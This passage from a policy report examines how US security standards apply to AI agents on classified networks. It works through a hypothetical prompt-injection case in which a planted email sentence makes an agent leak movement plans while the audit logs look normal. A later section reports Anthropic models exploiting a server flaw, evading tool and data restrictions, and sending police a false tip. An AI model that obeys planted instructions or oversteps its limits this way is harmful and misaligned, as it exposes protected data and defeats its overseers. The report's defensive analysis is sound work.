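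Contractors have a larger gap. None of the 110 requirements in SP 800-171 Revision 2 corresponds directly to SI-10 or SI-7, the nearest controls for prompt injection and tampered model files, so a contractor could meet every requirement and still lack both. If it adopted an AI overlay as written, the overlay would depend on safeguards the contractor might not have.

### Guidance that teams can use now

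Until the overlays are ready, teams can use guidance from the Defense Department, MITRE, and NSA and its partners.

| Guidance | Intended for | What it adds | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department tailoring guide, July 2025 | Teams that build, run or approve the department's AI systems | Recommended controls for each stage of an AI system's life, based on CNSSI 1253 | No |
| *SAFE-AI*, April 2025 | Cybersecurity and AI professionals, especially assessors | Threats matched to SP 800-53 controls, interview questions and the risks that remain | No |
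| NSA and CISA joint guidance, April 2024 | Organizations that install AI systems made by others | Practical steps for protecting the servers, weights and connections | No |

The Defense Department's guide is the most useful of the three for a classified military system because it already uses CNSSI 1253. It covers both the department's own systems and those that contractors operate on its behalf. The guide recommends controls for design, development, deployment and monitoring, and draws heavily on ATLAS, MITRE's public collection of attacks on AI systems.

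The guide also covers how the parts of an AI system inherit safeguards from one another. A model can rely on some of the safeguards of the servers it runs on, but its developers need to know which ones and what weaknesses the servers have. Teams may depart from the recommended controls if they record their reasons in the security plan, so that the authorizing official can judge the risk.

The Defense Department calls the guide "tailoring guidance and best practices" and lets each of its organizations decide how much risk to accept, though authorization is still mandatory. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already in use, but organizations are supposed to consult it during their annual reviews. It is tied to the Risk Management Framework, which the department began replacing two months after the guide came out, so some of its instructions may need updating.

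*SAFE-AI* suits civilian agencies better because it works directly with SP 800-53. Kressel and colleagues divide an AI system into its environment, its software platform, the model and the data, and ask assessors to check how each threat is handled in each part. For poisoning, an assessor might ask the data team how it vets sources and the platform team who can change the files. The questions help assessors who have only worked on conventional systems. The report is MITRE's own and does not represent government policy.

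Kressel and colleagues also say that if a model's weights change after it is exposed to sensitive information, the organization must treat the model itself as sensitive. ISOO leaves this question open. Teams ordinarily develop software on a less protected system and then move it to a more protected one. Under this rule, a model trained on Secret data in the more protected system can't go back to the less protected one for repairs.

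Neither document sets a limit on wrong answers. The Defense Department leaves performance to its other AI guidance, and *SAFE-AI* excludes reliability from its scope.

The joint guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, comes from NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the FBI and agencies in Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. It is for organizations that install an outside developer's model on their own premises or in a private cloud. It recommends verifying model files before use, isolating the weights and restricting access to the model's interfaces. It also advises fully evaluating each new version before putting it into service. This evaluation is easier on a Secret network, where the agency's own staff install the model, than with a rented service, whose provider can change versions before telling the agency.

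## How access control and audit logs treat an AI agent

Models still follow some hidden instructions, so an agency also has to limit what a hijacked agent can open and send. Access control software allows or refuses each request for a file or tool, and audit logs record those requests. Engineers designed these systems for people and for programs that behave predictably.

### How a system decides to allow a request

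Suppose an Army officer opens a report on a Secret network. The system takes four steps:

1. It identifies the requester. The officer inserts a smart card and types a PIN, and the system ties everything in that session to the officer's account.
2. It checks permissions. Software compares the account with the rules for that report, which might list the people who can read it or limit it to one unit.
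3. It enforces the result. The program that guards the report opens it or refuses.
4. It records the event. The log gains an entry with the account, the report, the time and the outcome.

The system doesn't check why the officer wants the report. Agencies rely on the officer's clearance, training and signed agreement for that.

Five controls in SP 800-53 cover most of this process:

| Control | What it requires | Lowest baseline that includes it | Assumption about who is acting |
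|---|---|---|---|
| AC-3, Access Enforcement | Enforce "approved authorizations" for access | Low | A user, or a program doing what that user wants |
| AC-4, Information Flow Enforcement | Let information move only along approved routes | Moderate | Anyone, provided the route is approved |
| AC-6, Least Privilege | Give only the access that a task needs | Moderate | Someone with predictable tasks |
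| IA-9, Service Identification and Authentication | Establish which program is connecting before communicating with it | None | A program that stays trustworthy once identified |
| AU-10, Non-repudiation | Provide "irrefutable evidence" of who took certain actions | High | A user who intended whatever their program did |

The NIST controls AC-6 and AU-10 both cover software processes "acting on behalf of" a person, such as a nightly backup program whose owner knows what it will do. An AI agent also acts on someone's behalf, but its next step can depend on what it has just read.

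A civilian agency with a moderate-impact system doesn't have to adopt IA-9 or AU-10, the two controls in the table that deal most directly with identifying who or what acted. Engineers on a classified system choose controls under CNSSI 1253 and could add both.

### One briefing, step by step

Suppose the officer asks an agent to prepare a briefing on whether the bridges along a supply route can carry tanks and send it to the planning team. The agent runs under the officer's account. It can search three document stores, which hold engineering surveys, intelligence reports and movement plans, and the officer has permission to read all three.

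One intelligence report quotes an email that the government collected from a foreign construction company. An adversary had planted a sentence in the email saying that any assessment of these bridges must also go to the whole regional staff. The agent finds a regional staff list of 340 people in the address book and sends the briefing to them as well as to the planning team.

| Step | Identity in use | Check that passes | What the log records | What the log can't show |
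|---|---|---|---|---|
| The officer makes the request | Officer | Smart card and PIN | The login and the request | How the agent interpreted the request |
| The agent searches three stores | Officer's account | AC-3: the officer may read all three | Search terms and 45 opened files | Why the agent opened those files |
| The agent reads the planted sentence | Officer's account | None, because the file is already open | Nothing new | Which sentence changed the agent's plan |
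| The agent drafts the briefing | Officer's account | The officer may save Secret files | A new file marked SECRET | Which facts came from which report |
| The agent emails the briefing | Officer's account | The officer may send email, and AC-4 allows Secret messages on a Secret network | Sender, recipients and time | That the officer never chose the regional list |

Everyone on the regional list has a Secret clearance, but only 60 people have permission to open the movement plans. At least 280 people therefore receive details from plans they aren't allowed to open. If one of them has been recruited by the adversary, the adversary will learn which route the tanks will take.

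Every control worked as configured. AC-3 protects the store that holds the plans, but not their contents once they are in an email. The agency's AC-4 rule checks only whether the message and the network are at the same level, though the agency could write a stricter one. The mail server never checks need-to-know, because the system leaves that judgment to the sender. A careful officer would have looked at the list's name and thought about who was on it.

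Officers also send email to the wrong list, but they can explain the mistake afterward and are unlikely to follow instructions from a foreign construction company.

### The confused deputy

Security engineers call this kind of failure the confused deputy problem. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into software. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder that held its usage statistics and the company's billing file. A user without access to the folder told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name. The operating system checked the compiler's permission instead of the user's, and the output overwrote the billing records.

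Hardy's solution was to attach authority to each request. The user would give the compiler a permission for one file, and the compiler would use only that permission to save the user's output.

In the briefing example, the agent is the deputy. The adversary has no account on the Secret network but gets the agent to use the officer's authority. This is harder to fix than the compiler's flaw because the agent's model can't reliably separate the officer's instructions from the adversary's, while the compiler's programmers could separate the user's file name from the company's.

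The main remedies would have changed the outcome in different ways:

| Remedy | Would it have stopped the email to the regional list? | Would the log distinguish the agent from the officer? |
|---|---|---|
| The agent borrows the officer's permissions | No | No |
| The agent has its own identity | Not by itself | Yes |
| The agent gets short-lived permission for one task | Yes, if the permission named the planning team's list | Yes, if the agent also has its own identity |
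| The officer approves each email | Only if the officer noticed the second list | Partly, because it would record the approval |
| Labels travel with the data | Yes, for people without access to the movement plans | No |

### Borrowing the user's permissions

Running the agent under the officer's account takes the least setup because the agency needs no new accounts. The agent also can't read anything that the officer can't. But it can use everything the officer has access to, including files unrelated to bridges.

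NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, warns against this arrangement because the agent can impersonate the user. It also calls giving agents one's own passwords and other credentials a "common pattern". AU-10 could make matters worse in the briefing example. If the mail program signs each message with the officer's digital key, the agency will have a valid signature as strong evidence that the officer sent Secret plans to 340 people, even though the officer never saw the recipient list.

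### Giving the agent its own identity

NIST recommends treating agents as "first-class entities", with their own identifiers, credentials and permissions tied to whoever operates them. The log could then record that briefing agent 12 sent the email on the officer's behalf. Some of the technology already exists. The SPIFFE framework issues cryptographic identities to running programs, and OAuth 2.0 is a standard for issuing tokens, digital passes that let a program use a service.

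An agency would have to issue, renew and cancel the keys for every agent, and decide what counts as the same agent. In the NIST concept paper *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask whether the details in an agent's identity should be fixed or depend on the task. Investigators can follow an agent's history if its identity is permanent, but its behavior may change under the same name when the agency installs a new model. If agents got a new identity for each task, a headquarters where 500 people each run 20 tasks a day would create 10,000 identities daily.

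A separate identity can also cause leaks if it has broad permissions. An agent that serves the whole headquarters may need access to everything any of its users can read. A clerk who can't open the movement plans could ask the agent to summarize them, just as Hardy's user reached the billing file through the compiler. The system can prevent this by allowing a request only when both the agent and the user have permission. That check would stop the clerk, but not the briefing email, because the officer and the agent both had permission to send it.

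Accountability gets harder when one agent starts another. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025) lists delegated authority among the complex long-term questions that highly autonomous agents raise. If the briefing agent starts a second agent to search the engineering surveys, the second agent needs access only to those surveys. According to NIST, the Transaction Tokens specification is meant to carry the original authorization along a chain of agents and narrow it at each handover.

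### Permission for one task

A short-lived token comes closest to Hardy's solution. When the officer makes the request, the system could issue a 30-minute token that lets the agent read only the three stores and email only the planning team. The mail server would reject any message from the agent to the regional list, whatever the agent had read.

This works only if the system takes the recipients from the officer's request before the agent opens any documents. If the agent could request a new token partway through the task, the planted sentence could influence what it requested.

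The token also needs protection. Many agents use long-lived keys or "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who obtains them. NIST notes that people often leave such credentials unprotected in configuration files and logs. One defense is a protocol called Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which requires a program presenting a token to prove that it also holds a secret key. In September, NIST (2026) finalized general guidelines on protecting tokens from misuse.

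The main drawback is that someone has to decide in advance what the agent will need. Booth and colleagues ask how an organization can establish least privilege for an agent whose actions "might not be fully predictable when deployed". If the agent needs flood records from a fourth store, it has to stop and ask for more access. An office could avoid these interruptions by issuing a token that covers every store for a whole day, but that token would give the agent almost as much access as the officer's own account.

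Even a narrowly scoped token doesn't control what the agent writes. An agent that can read the movement plans and email the planning team could send details from the plans to team members who aren't allowed to open them.

A simpler precaution is to remove the agent's email tool. The agent could save the briefing in the officer's folder and leave the officer to send it. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, recommends a similar principle called "least agency" in *Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026). The principle, which comes from the security group OWASP, is to give an agent only as much autonomy as its task requires. Sending a single briefing would take the officer less than a minute, but an agent that sends 2,000 routine supply notices a day couldn't do its job without the email tool.

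### Asking a person first

The agency could instead require the officer to approve certain actions before the agent takes them. If the agent had to ask before opening each of the 45 files and sending each of the two emails, the officer would get 47 requests, and the only dangerous one might come last. NIST calls the likely result "consent fatigue", in which users click "allow" out of habit to keep the work moving. Attackers already exploit this habit by sending people login requests until they approve one.

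Asking only before emails would reduce the number of requests to two. The officer would learn almost nothing from "Send briefing?" but would probably catch the mistake if the prompt read "Send to 340 people, at least 280 of whom can't open the movement plans?" The mail software should generate the prompt, because a hijacked agent might describe the email misleadingly.

Another approach is for the officer to approve a plan at the start, which NIST compares to a flight plan. The plan would allow three searches and one email to the planning team, and separate software would block anything else. This limits who can receive the email in much the same way as a task-specific token. It also has the same weakness, because if the plan only requires the agent to "share with relevant staff", the agent could still pick the regional list.

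Agents can also ask people for information, and a hijacked agent might ask for a password. The Model Context Protocol, a common way of connecting models to tools, includes a feature for asking users questions but warns against using it to request sensitive information.

As with the digital escorts, a record of the approval is useful evidence only if the officer had a real chance to judge the action.

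### Labels that travel with the data

Of these remedies, labels deal with need-to-know most directly. Each document carries a label showing its classification level and who can read it, and anything the agent writes inherits the labels of its sources. The mail server could then compare the briefing's label with each recipient's permissions and block delivery to people who can't open the movement plans. SP 800-53 covers such labels in AC-16, Security and Privacy Attributes, a control that isn't in any baseline.

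The same rule could also block people who should receive the briefing. If three of the 12 people on the planning team aren't among the 60 with access to the plans, the server would refuse to send them the briefing, even if the officer had a good reason to tell them about the route. Someone would have to give them access first or override the label, and frequent overrides would cause the same fatigue as frequent approval requests.

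Labels on an agent's output become more restrictive as the agent reads more. If an agent writes a briefing from three data stores, one of which holds movement plans, the briefing inherits the restrictions of all three, even if it uses only one harmless fact from the movement plans. Software can track which files an agent opened much more easily than which facts it used. It also can't track a label that someone forgot to add or that a cross-domain solution removed.

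A different kind of label would record whether a document comes from a trusted source. Booth and colleagues propose tracking the origin of prompts and data so that software can use it when deciding whether to allow an agent's action. An agency could require approval for any email an agent sends after reading outside material. This rule would have held the briefing email for approval. But intelligence staff read outside material all day, so their agents would need approval for nearly every message.

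Labels also don't solve the compilation problem, in which documents that are harmless individually reveal a secret when combined. The concept paper asks how to determine the sensitivity of data that an agent has combined, and whether the user may see the result, but doesn't propose a method.

### What a log would need to explain a choice

Giving the agent its own identity shows investigators who acted. To learn why it chose the regional list, they would also need the officer's request, the standing instructions, all the documents in the order the model received them, every tool call and the model version.

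If the 45 files average 2,000 words, they total 90,000 words. Agent software usually resends the growing conversation to the model at each step. If it called the model 30 times with an average input of 45,000 words, a log of every full input would contain 1.35 million words for one briefing. The agency could instead save each document once and record the order in which the model received the documents.

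With those records, investigators could repeat the task 20 times with the planted sentence and 20 times without it, using test tools that don't send real email. If the agent chose the regional list in 18 of the runs with the sentence and none of the runs without it, the sentence almost certainly caused the choice. They would need the same version of the model, which a cloud company might already have replaced.

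An easier option is to have the agent record a reason for each action. Booth and colleagues ask how agents could log their "actions and intent" in a tamper-proof and verifiable way. Tamper-proof storage can show that nobody changed the reason later, but not that the reason was true. A hijacked agent might also have instructions to conceal what it did, as in the public competition run by Gray Swan. Investigators could use the stated reason as a lead but shouldn't treat it as proof.

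The reason for an agent's action can determine which guidance applies. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) is voluntary guidance, mainly for organizations that train or evaluate advanced agents, and includes collecting and keeping evidence. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant actions that break its operator's limits, without direction from the operator or an adversary. The briefing email would fall outside that definition because an adversary directed it. If the agent had picked the regional list through its own misjudgment, the email might qualify, but an ordinary log would look the same in both cases.

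Logs can also look normal when something is wrong. According to Enterprise Security Tech, joint guidance from CISA and other cybersecurity agencies describes hijacked agents with excessive permissions taking sensitive data "while appearing legitimate in audit logs". In the briefing example, the log contains 45 permitted file openings and two permitted emails, so there might be no investigation unless a recipient complained.

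### NIST's work on standards for agents

In January 2026, NIST's CAISI asked the public how to measure and improve the security of agents, with responses due March 9, according to ANSI's *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026). NIST's concept paper followed on February 5, with comments due April 2.

On February 17, CAISI launched a broader program, described in NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation*. It supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity. The program aims to encourage adoption as well as security, and NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) says the program's guidelines will be voluntary.

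Of these efforts, the concept paper is the most relevant to access control. Booth and colleagues propose a laboratory project that would apply existing identity standards, including OAuth and SPIFFE, to agents and publish a guide to what worked. One possible use is an office agent that manages calendars, prepares policy documents and draws on several data sources, similar to the briefing example.

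The paper's scope excludes some systems in government use, such as the dam assistant and other retrieval systems that only answer questions. It also excludes agents from untrusted outside sources, and the paper doesn't discuss classified information or CUI. Its proposed standards could work on a Secret network, but the agency would have to run the identity and token services there itself.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the concept paper drew more than 600 formal responses. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Cybersecurity Coalition, an industry group, told NIST that agents are an evolution of AI and that new work should build on existing standards.

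In its response to CAISI's request, FDD also wants to build on existing standards but is more critical of them. It says that SP 800-53 has gaps in access control, identification, auditing and supply chain security, and that the standard assumes an organization can attribute each action to a specific actor. FDD doesn't identify which controls fall short. The briefing example supports its point about attribution, though some of the gap comes from baselines that leave out useful controls NIST has already written.

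FDD also argues that most agent failures are "authority failures", in which someone gave an agent permission it should never have had. It offers no count of failures to support "most", but the idea leads to a practical method in which designers start with the worst thing an agent could do and make it impossible, instead of looking for every way an attacker might cause it. For the briefing agent, they might decide it must never send movement plans to anyone without access to them. They could then remove its email tool or have the mail server enforce the plans' labels.

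FDD asked NIST to prioritize the SP 800-53 overlays for agents, which NIST had planned to publish last, and to publish interim guidance for agencies that can't wait. The identity project has moved a little faster than the overlays. NIST published its August blog post on common mistakes, which draws on the comments, and a second post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), on October 27. It has also released a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously. But in November, the project's page at NIST's cybersecurity center (NCCoE), *Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, still described the demonstration as a "potential" project.

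On November 9, NIST (2026) released a draft taxonomy of attacks that focuses on agents and has a separate index for them. Comments are open until December 18. Once the taxonomy is final, the agent overlays can use a common set of names for the attacks that their controls need to address.

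## Decisions that AI systems make with controlled information

The briefing agent disclosed movement plans to people who weren't allowed to open them, but an agent can also make a harmful decision without disclosing anything. Suppose an agent on a Secret network reads 400 reports overnight and forwards the 20 it judges most urgent to a watch officer. It leaves out the only report that a militia is preparing to attack an embassy, so the officer doesn't learn about the attack. The agent broke no security rule. It had permission to read the reports and forward 20, and all 400 are still secret, unaltered and available to anyone who searches for them.

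Security standards protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. They don't require anyone to check whether a decision made with that information was sound, authorized or reversible. A decision can meet one of these criteria and fail another. For example, an agent authorized to choose which reports an officer reads might choose badly, but the officer could reverse the choice by reading the rest in time. Sending an ally a useful warning might be sound but unauthorized, and nobody could take it back.

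### Whether existing controls already cover decisions

A defender of SP 800-53 could argue that its controls already cover all of this. AC-3(2), Dual Authorization, requires two people to approve any action on a list that the agency writes, which could include declassifying a document. CP-9 requires backups, and CP-10 requires a way to restore a system. Integrity, read broadly, could include the accuracy of a system's output.

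| Question about a decision | Controls that might answer it | What they miss |
|---|---|---|
| Was it sound? | SI-7 and SI-10 catch altered files and invalid input | A wrong conclusion drawn from genuine documents |
| Was it authorized? | AC-3 and AC-3(2) allow or block an action on the system | Whether the law lets software make that choice |
| Can anyone reverse it? | CP-9 and CP-10 restore lost data | A secret that someone has already read |

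The federal definition of integrity covers improper changes and authenticity, so the broad reading of the term doesn't fit. Dual authorization comes closer to governing a decision, but no baseline includes it. Even if an agency adopts it, the system records only that two people approved, and both may have relied on the same mistaken summary.

Existing standards let agencies govern an AI system's decisions but don't set a minimum level of performance. The authorizing official must weigh risks to the agency's mission as well as its data, and can attach any condition to an approval. For example, the official could refuse to approve the watch officer's agent until it missed fewer than one urgent report in 1,000. The Defense Department's new software instruction also requires performance benchmarks for AI, but an official could accept a much weaker benchmark and still follow the rules.

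White House policy also treats the two subjects separately. Office of Management and Budget (OMB) memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), sets the general federal policy on AI. A footnote in the memorandum describes accepting the risk of an AI use as "separate from" authorizing the information system. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines "AI security" as protecting confidentiality, integrity and availability, and uses a different term, "controllability", for the ability to monitor a system's outcomes and correct them.

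### Decisions that only people may make

Current rules assign four important decisions about controlled information to particular officials. The rules don't mention AI, so what AI may do depends on what they don't specify.

| Decision | Who makes it | What AI may do | What AI may not do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify new information | An original classification authority | Suggest a level and draft the reasons | Set the level |
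| Declassify | The official who classified it, a successor or supervisor, or someone with written authority | Flag sensitive passages and draft a recommendation | Approve the change |
| Disclose to a foreign government | A designated disclosure official | Compare a request with existing agreements and draft an edited version | Approve the disclosure |
| Accept a system's risk | The authorizing official | Summarize test results and draft the security plan | Sign the authorization |

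**Classifying.** Under Executive Order 13526, the President, the Vice President, agency heads and other officials the President designates can classify information, and they can delegate this power only to government officials. Those officials must take training every year or lose the authority until they do. The order also requires them to be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure could cause, and an official who signs a model's account of that damage without understanding it arguably can't. The order calls for "accurate and accountable application of classification standards" (reprinted in Open Casebook's *Government Control of Technical Information*), and software can't be accountable in the way an official can.

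Historically valuable records are generally declassified automatically after 25 years unless an agency exempts them, without a decision about each page. People wrote that rule in advance, and anyone who knows a document's date can predict the result. But a model that reads each page and decides whether it is still sensitive would be exercising judgment, which the executive order on classification assigns to officials.

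**Disclosing to foreign governments.** In the Defense Department, foreign disclosure officers decide whether to share information with another government, based on factors such as whether that government would protect it and what the United States would gain. An AI assistant on a network shared with allies could make this decision by accident. If it can search both American and shared files, any answer it gives an allied officer may disclose American information. A disclosure officer could instead clear a set of documents in advance and limit the assistant to them.

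NIST lets an authorizing official's representative do almost everything except make and sign the final decision to accept risk. AI could help in the same way, but a mistake in its summary of the test results could mislead the official.

None of these rules specifies how much work an official must do before signing. An official who approves 500 AI recommendations in a morning has technically made each decision, just as one who spends an hour on each document has.

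### The Pentagon's classification pilot

On October 5, 2026, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered a small trial of automated classification to start within six months, according to *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information* (Lawrence, 2026). The Defense Department will use the Automated Classification Management Environment (ACME), a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. By late November, the rollout had begun, according to Federal News Network's *DoD rolls out new system to improve classified information handling* (2026).

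Feinberg blames the current procedures for incorrect classifications, slow public release and vital data that offices can't share. In August, the Air Force said that hundreds of officials were using outdated tools, that errors were frequent and that too much was classified. It also reported a backlog of about 140 million paper pages, which would take one person about 1,300 years of full-time work to read at one minute per page.

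In AFCEA's *Call To Revolutionize the Document Classification Process*, Winston Beauchamp, a former Air Force security director, calls for using language models to transform classification guides.

If the pilot succeeds, ACME is to become "the single, digital authoritative reference" for the department's original classification decisions. That phrase could describe three quite different systems:

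- ACME stores decisions that officials have made, and staff look them up. This fits the executive order and would help with outdated guides.
- ACME recommends a level for new information, and an official decides. This also fits the order, provided the official really considers the recommendation.
- ACME's answer stands unless someone objects. This would give the decision to software, and a deputy secretary can't change a presidential order by memo.

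The department didn't immediately tell Lawrence which models the pilot would use. The U.S. Air Force version of the department's information security manual, last changed in 2020, applies to service members, civilian employees and some contractor staff. It contains no guidance on how to treat a recommendation from software.

Josh Wallin, who studies AI at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, told Lawrence that automation could reduce both over- and under-classification. He also thinks most information isn't sensitive enough for a mistake to matter much. For the rest, the worry is that AI could misclassify it faster and staff might share it before anyone noticed. An adversary might then steal it from an ally with weaker security, or work out a secret by combining several declassified documents.

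Even a very accurate system would make many mistakes at this scale. Suppose ACME sorted the whole backlog, sent 1% of the pages to human reviewers and cleared the rest for release. If it were wrong about one cleared page in 10,000, it would release nearly 14,000 pages that should have stayed secret. Human reviewers might be no more accurate, but they would work slowly enough that someone could notice a pattern of errors before they finished.

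The department can also undo over-classification more easily than under-classification, because officials can lower a page's level at any time but can't recall a page that an adversary has copied. In original classification, officials must still resolve significant doubt against classifying, even though this difference seems to favor keeping anything doubtful classified. An ACME that did so would therefore repeat the over-classification that Feinberg wants to end.

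If the department scores ACME on agreement with past decisions, a high score could mean that the software has learned officials' bad habits. A better test would be to have several trained officials classify the same documents independently, discuss their disagreements and compare ACME with the result. The department would also need to count over-classification and under-classification separately, because under-classifying 50 pages in 1,000 could do far more damage than over-classifying 50, even though the overall accuracy would be the same.

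### The federal AI policy stops at national security systems

Civilian agencies already have rules about AI decisions, which are much closer to what the watch officer needs than anything in SP 800-53. M-25-21 sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI* reproduces the full definition, which also covers critical infrastructure and information marked as sensitive.

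The dam assistant could easily qualify, because a wrong answer about a crack might endanger people downstream. The agency would then have to:

- Test the assistant before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world results.
- Assess its likely effects, have someone who didn't build it review the assessment, and get a signature from the official who accepts the risk.
- Monitor its performance and look for changes after deployment.
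- Train the engineers who use it and provide suitable human oversight, with a fail-safe where practicable.
- Give people affected by its decisions a human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate.

Testing and monitoring help agencies judge whether decisions are sound. The signature makes someone responsible for allowing the decisions, and the fail-safe and appeals help reverse them. Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that they follow these practices. An agency must stop using high-impact AI that doesn't comply, even if the system has a valid authorization to operate.

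The policy has weaknesses. An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or seriously impede critical operations. Small, short pilots are exempt if the officer certifies them. An agency could also argue that its AI only assists people and isn't a principal basis for their decisions. The dam agency could make that argument as long as its engineers actually check every answer.

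The largest gap is that M-25-21 doesn't cover AI that is part of a national security system. If the dam agency's military counterpart installs the same model to answer questions about Secret reports, the counterpart has to meet stricter security requirements but doesn't have to follow any of the practices for high-impact AI. The same exclusion would apply to ACME when it handles classified documents. Intelligence agencies are exempt from the high-impact practices even on their ordinary systems, though OMB encourages them to follow the practices.

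Outsiders are also less able to find out what these systems do. Civilian agencies must publish inventories of their AI uses, but OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) excludes AI in national security systems and intelligence agencies. Some of that secrecy is necessary, since a list of an intelligence agency's AI uses could reveal what it is investigating.

OMB says other policies govern national security systems, such as a Defense Department strategy for responsible AI, a set of ethical principles for intelligence agencies, and Defense Department Directive 3000.09.

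### The directive on autonomous weapons

Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, is the best-known American rule on what a machine may decide by itself, but it covers only weapon systems. The department issued it in November 2012 and last updated it in January 2023, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). The directive requires designs that let commanders and operators use "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and senior officials must review certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding.

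The directive distinguishes weapons by who selects the target. An autonomous weapon can select and attack targets without further action by an operator, while a semi-autonomous one attacks only targets that an operator has selected. Software that only chooses what the operator reads isn't a weapon. If an agent picks 20 of 400 reports for the operator and omits the one showing that a building is a school, the operator may select that building as a target. The weapon would still meet the directive's definition of semi-autonomous, even though software had shaped the decision.

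ACME, the briefing agent and the dam assistant's military counterpart all fall outside the directive for the same reason. The department could adopt the directive's method by requiring a senior review before an agent is allowed to release information or drop reports without a person checking. Fully reviewing every office assistant would be excessive, so the department would first have to define which information decisions are serious enough to require a review.

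### NSPM-11 and the missing update

In NSPM-11, signed on June 5, 2026, President Trump gave the Defense Department 90 days, until September 3, to revise Directive 3000.09 on autonomous weapons. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* argued that the directive's definitions needed only an update. By early December, there was no public sign of the new version, so the 2023 text appears to remain in force.

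NSPM-11 replaced the *National Security Memorandum on AI* (NSM-25), which President Biden had signed in October 2024, and rescinded NSM-25's "associated guidance". A framework published with NSM-25 had banned some uses of AI in national security systems, identified high-impact uses and set minimum practices for managing their risks. It covered much of what M-25-21 covers for other federal systems.

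The administration says earlier policies created "undue bureaucracy", slowed the adoption of AI and left the government dependent on single suppliers while competitors moved ahead. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) says the new policy will help meet "surging demand" and preserve clear accountability. Under NSPM-11, AI for national security must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. Commanders and agency heads remain responsible for keeping its use lawful.

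In *White House National Security AI Memorandum Takes Meaningful Steps*, Rocco praises the memorandum on behalf of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and highlights its call to update military AI policies and hire technical staff.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, strongly disagrees. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says that NSPM-11 removed the old framework without replacing it with anything similar. It also objects to the memorandum's reference to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", because constitutional protections also cover many noncitizens in the United States. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) is less hostile but similarly criticizes the enforcement as "thin", with no dedicated body or reporting requirement to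 check that commanders comply, though it considers the language on accountability strong.

The memorandum contains no replacement framework, as EPIC says, but the White House did order one. The Committee on National Security Systems and OMB had 90 days to issue a policy for governing AI in national security systems. The policy should match M-25-21 "to the extent appropriate," which gives them wide discretion to omit its testing and oversight practices. If the policy includes those practices, it could close much of the gap for Secret and Top Secret systems. A team building an AI system for a classified network should ask its authorizing official for the current policy and for any relevant instructions in NSPM-11's classified annex.

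The memorandum also ordered common methods for testing AI for national security, due by October 3. These methods could help an official decide whether the watch officer's agent is good enough, particularly if they include a test for missed reports. A separate strategy, with the same deadline, covers "baseline AI security practices". Its stated purpose is to protect the confidentiality, integrity and availability of critical AI systems, so it may do little about unsound decisions.

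Small Wars Journal predicts that the new version of Directive 3000.09 will be more permissive about lower-risk and nonlethal uses while keeping human control of lethal ones. If the department wrote rules for nonlethal autonomy, agents that handle information could come under a directive on autonomy for the first time, which could be useful even if the rules were fairly loose.

### Agents that go beyond what people intended

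AI systems can make unsound or unauthorized decisions without an attacker's involvement. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 9, 2026) described four kinds of behavior by its Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions on data that required payment or a token, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a webpage-fetching tool. Some cases involved websites run by federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic says the known cases had "minimal real-world impact".

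A false police tip sent by Claude Haiku 4.5 shows how hard it is to list everything an agent shouldn't do. In July, the model was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen webpages, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). It reached a page about an unsolved killing in Philadelphia and sent the police an invented tip. Anthropic had told it not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. But Anthropic, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), said the instructions "did not rule out form submissions", so the model may not, strictly speaking, have broken any of them.

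A person given the same list would almost certainly have understood that inventing evidence in a murder case was not allowed. Agencies rely on that kind of understanding when they give employees short instructions such as "send this to whoever needs it".

The police marked the tip as spam and didn't pass it to investigators. They called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring catches such behavior.

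These cases are weak evidence about how often an agent would misbehave on an accredited government network. Anthropic published examples from its own tests and internal work rather than a rate. An agent on a Secret network couldn't reach a public police form or a link-shortening service. Anthropic also considers these actions much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it reported in July and September. It said that in those incidents the models' misconduct had stayed within the narrow scope of the exercises, that the models had sometimes tried to stop, and that similar behavior was unlikely in ordinary use.

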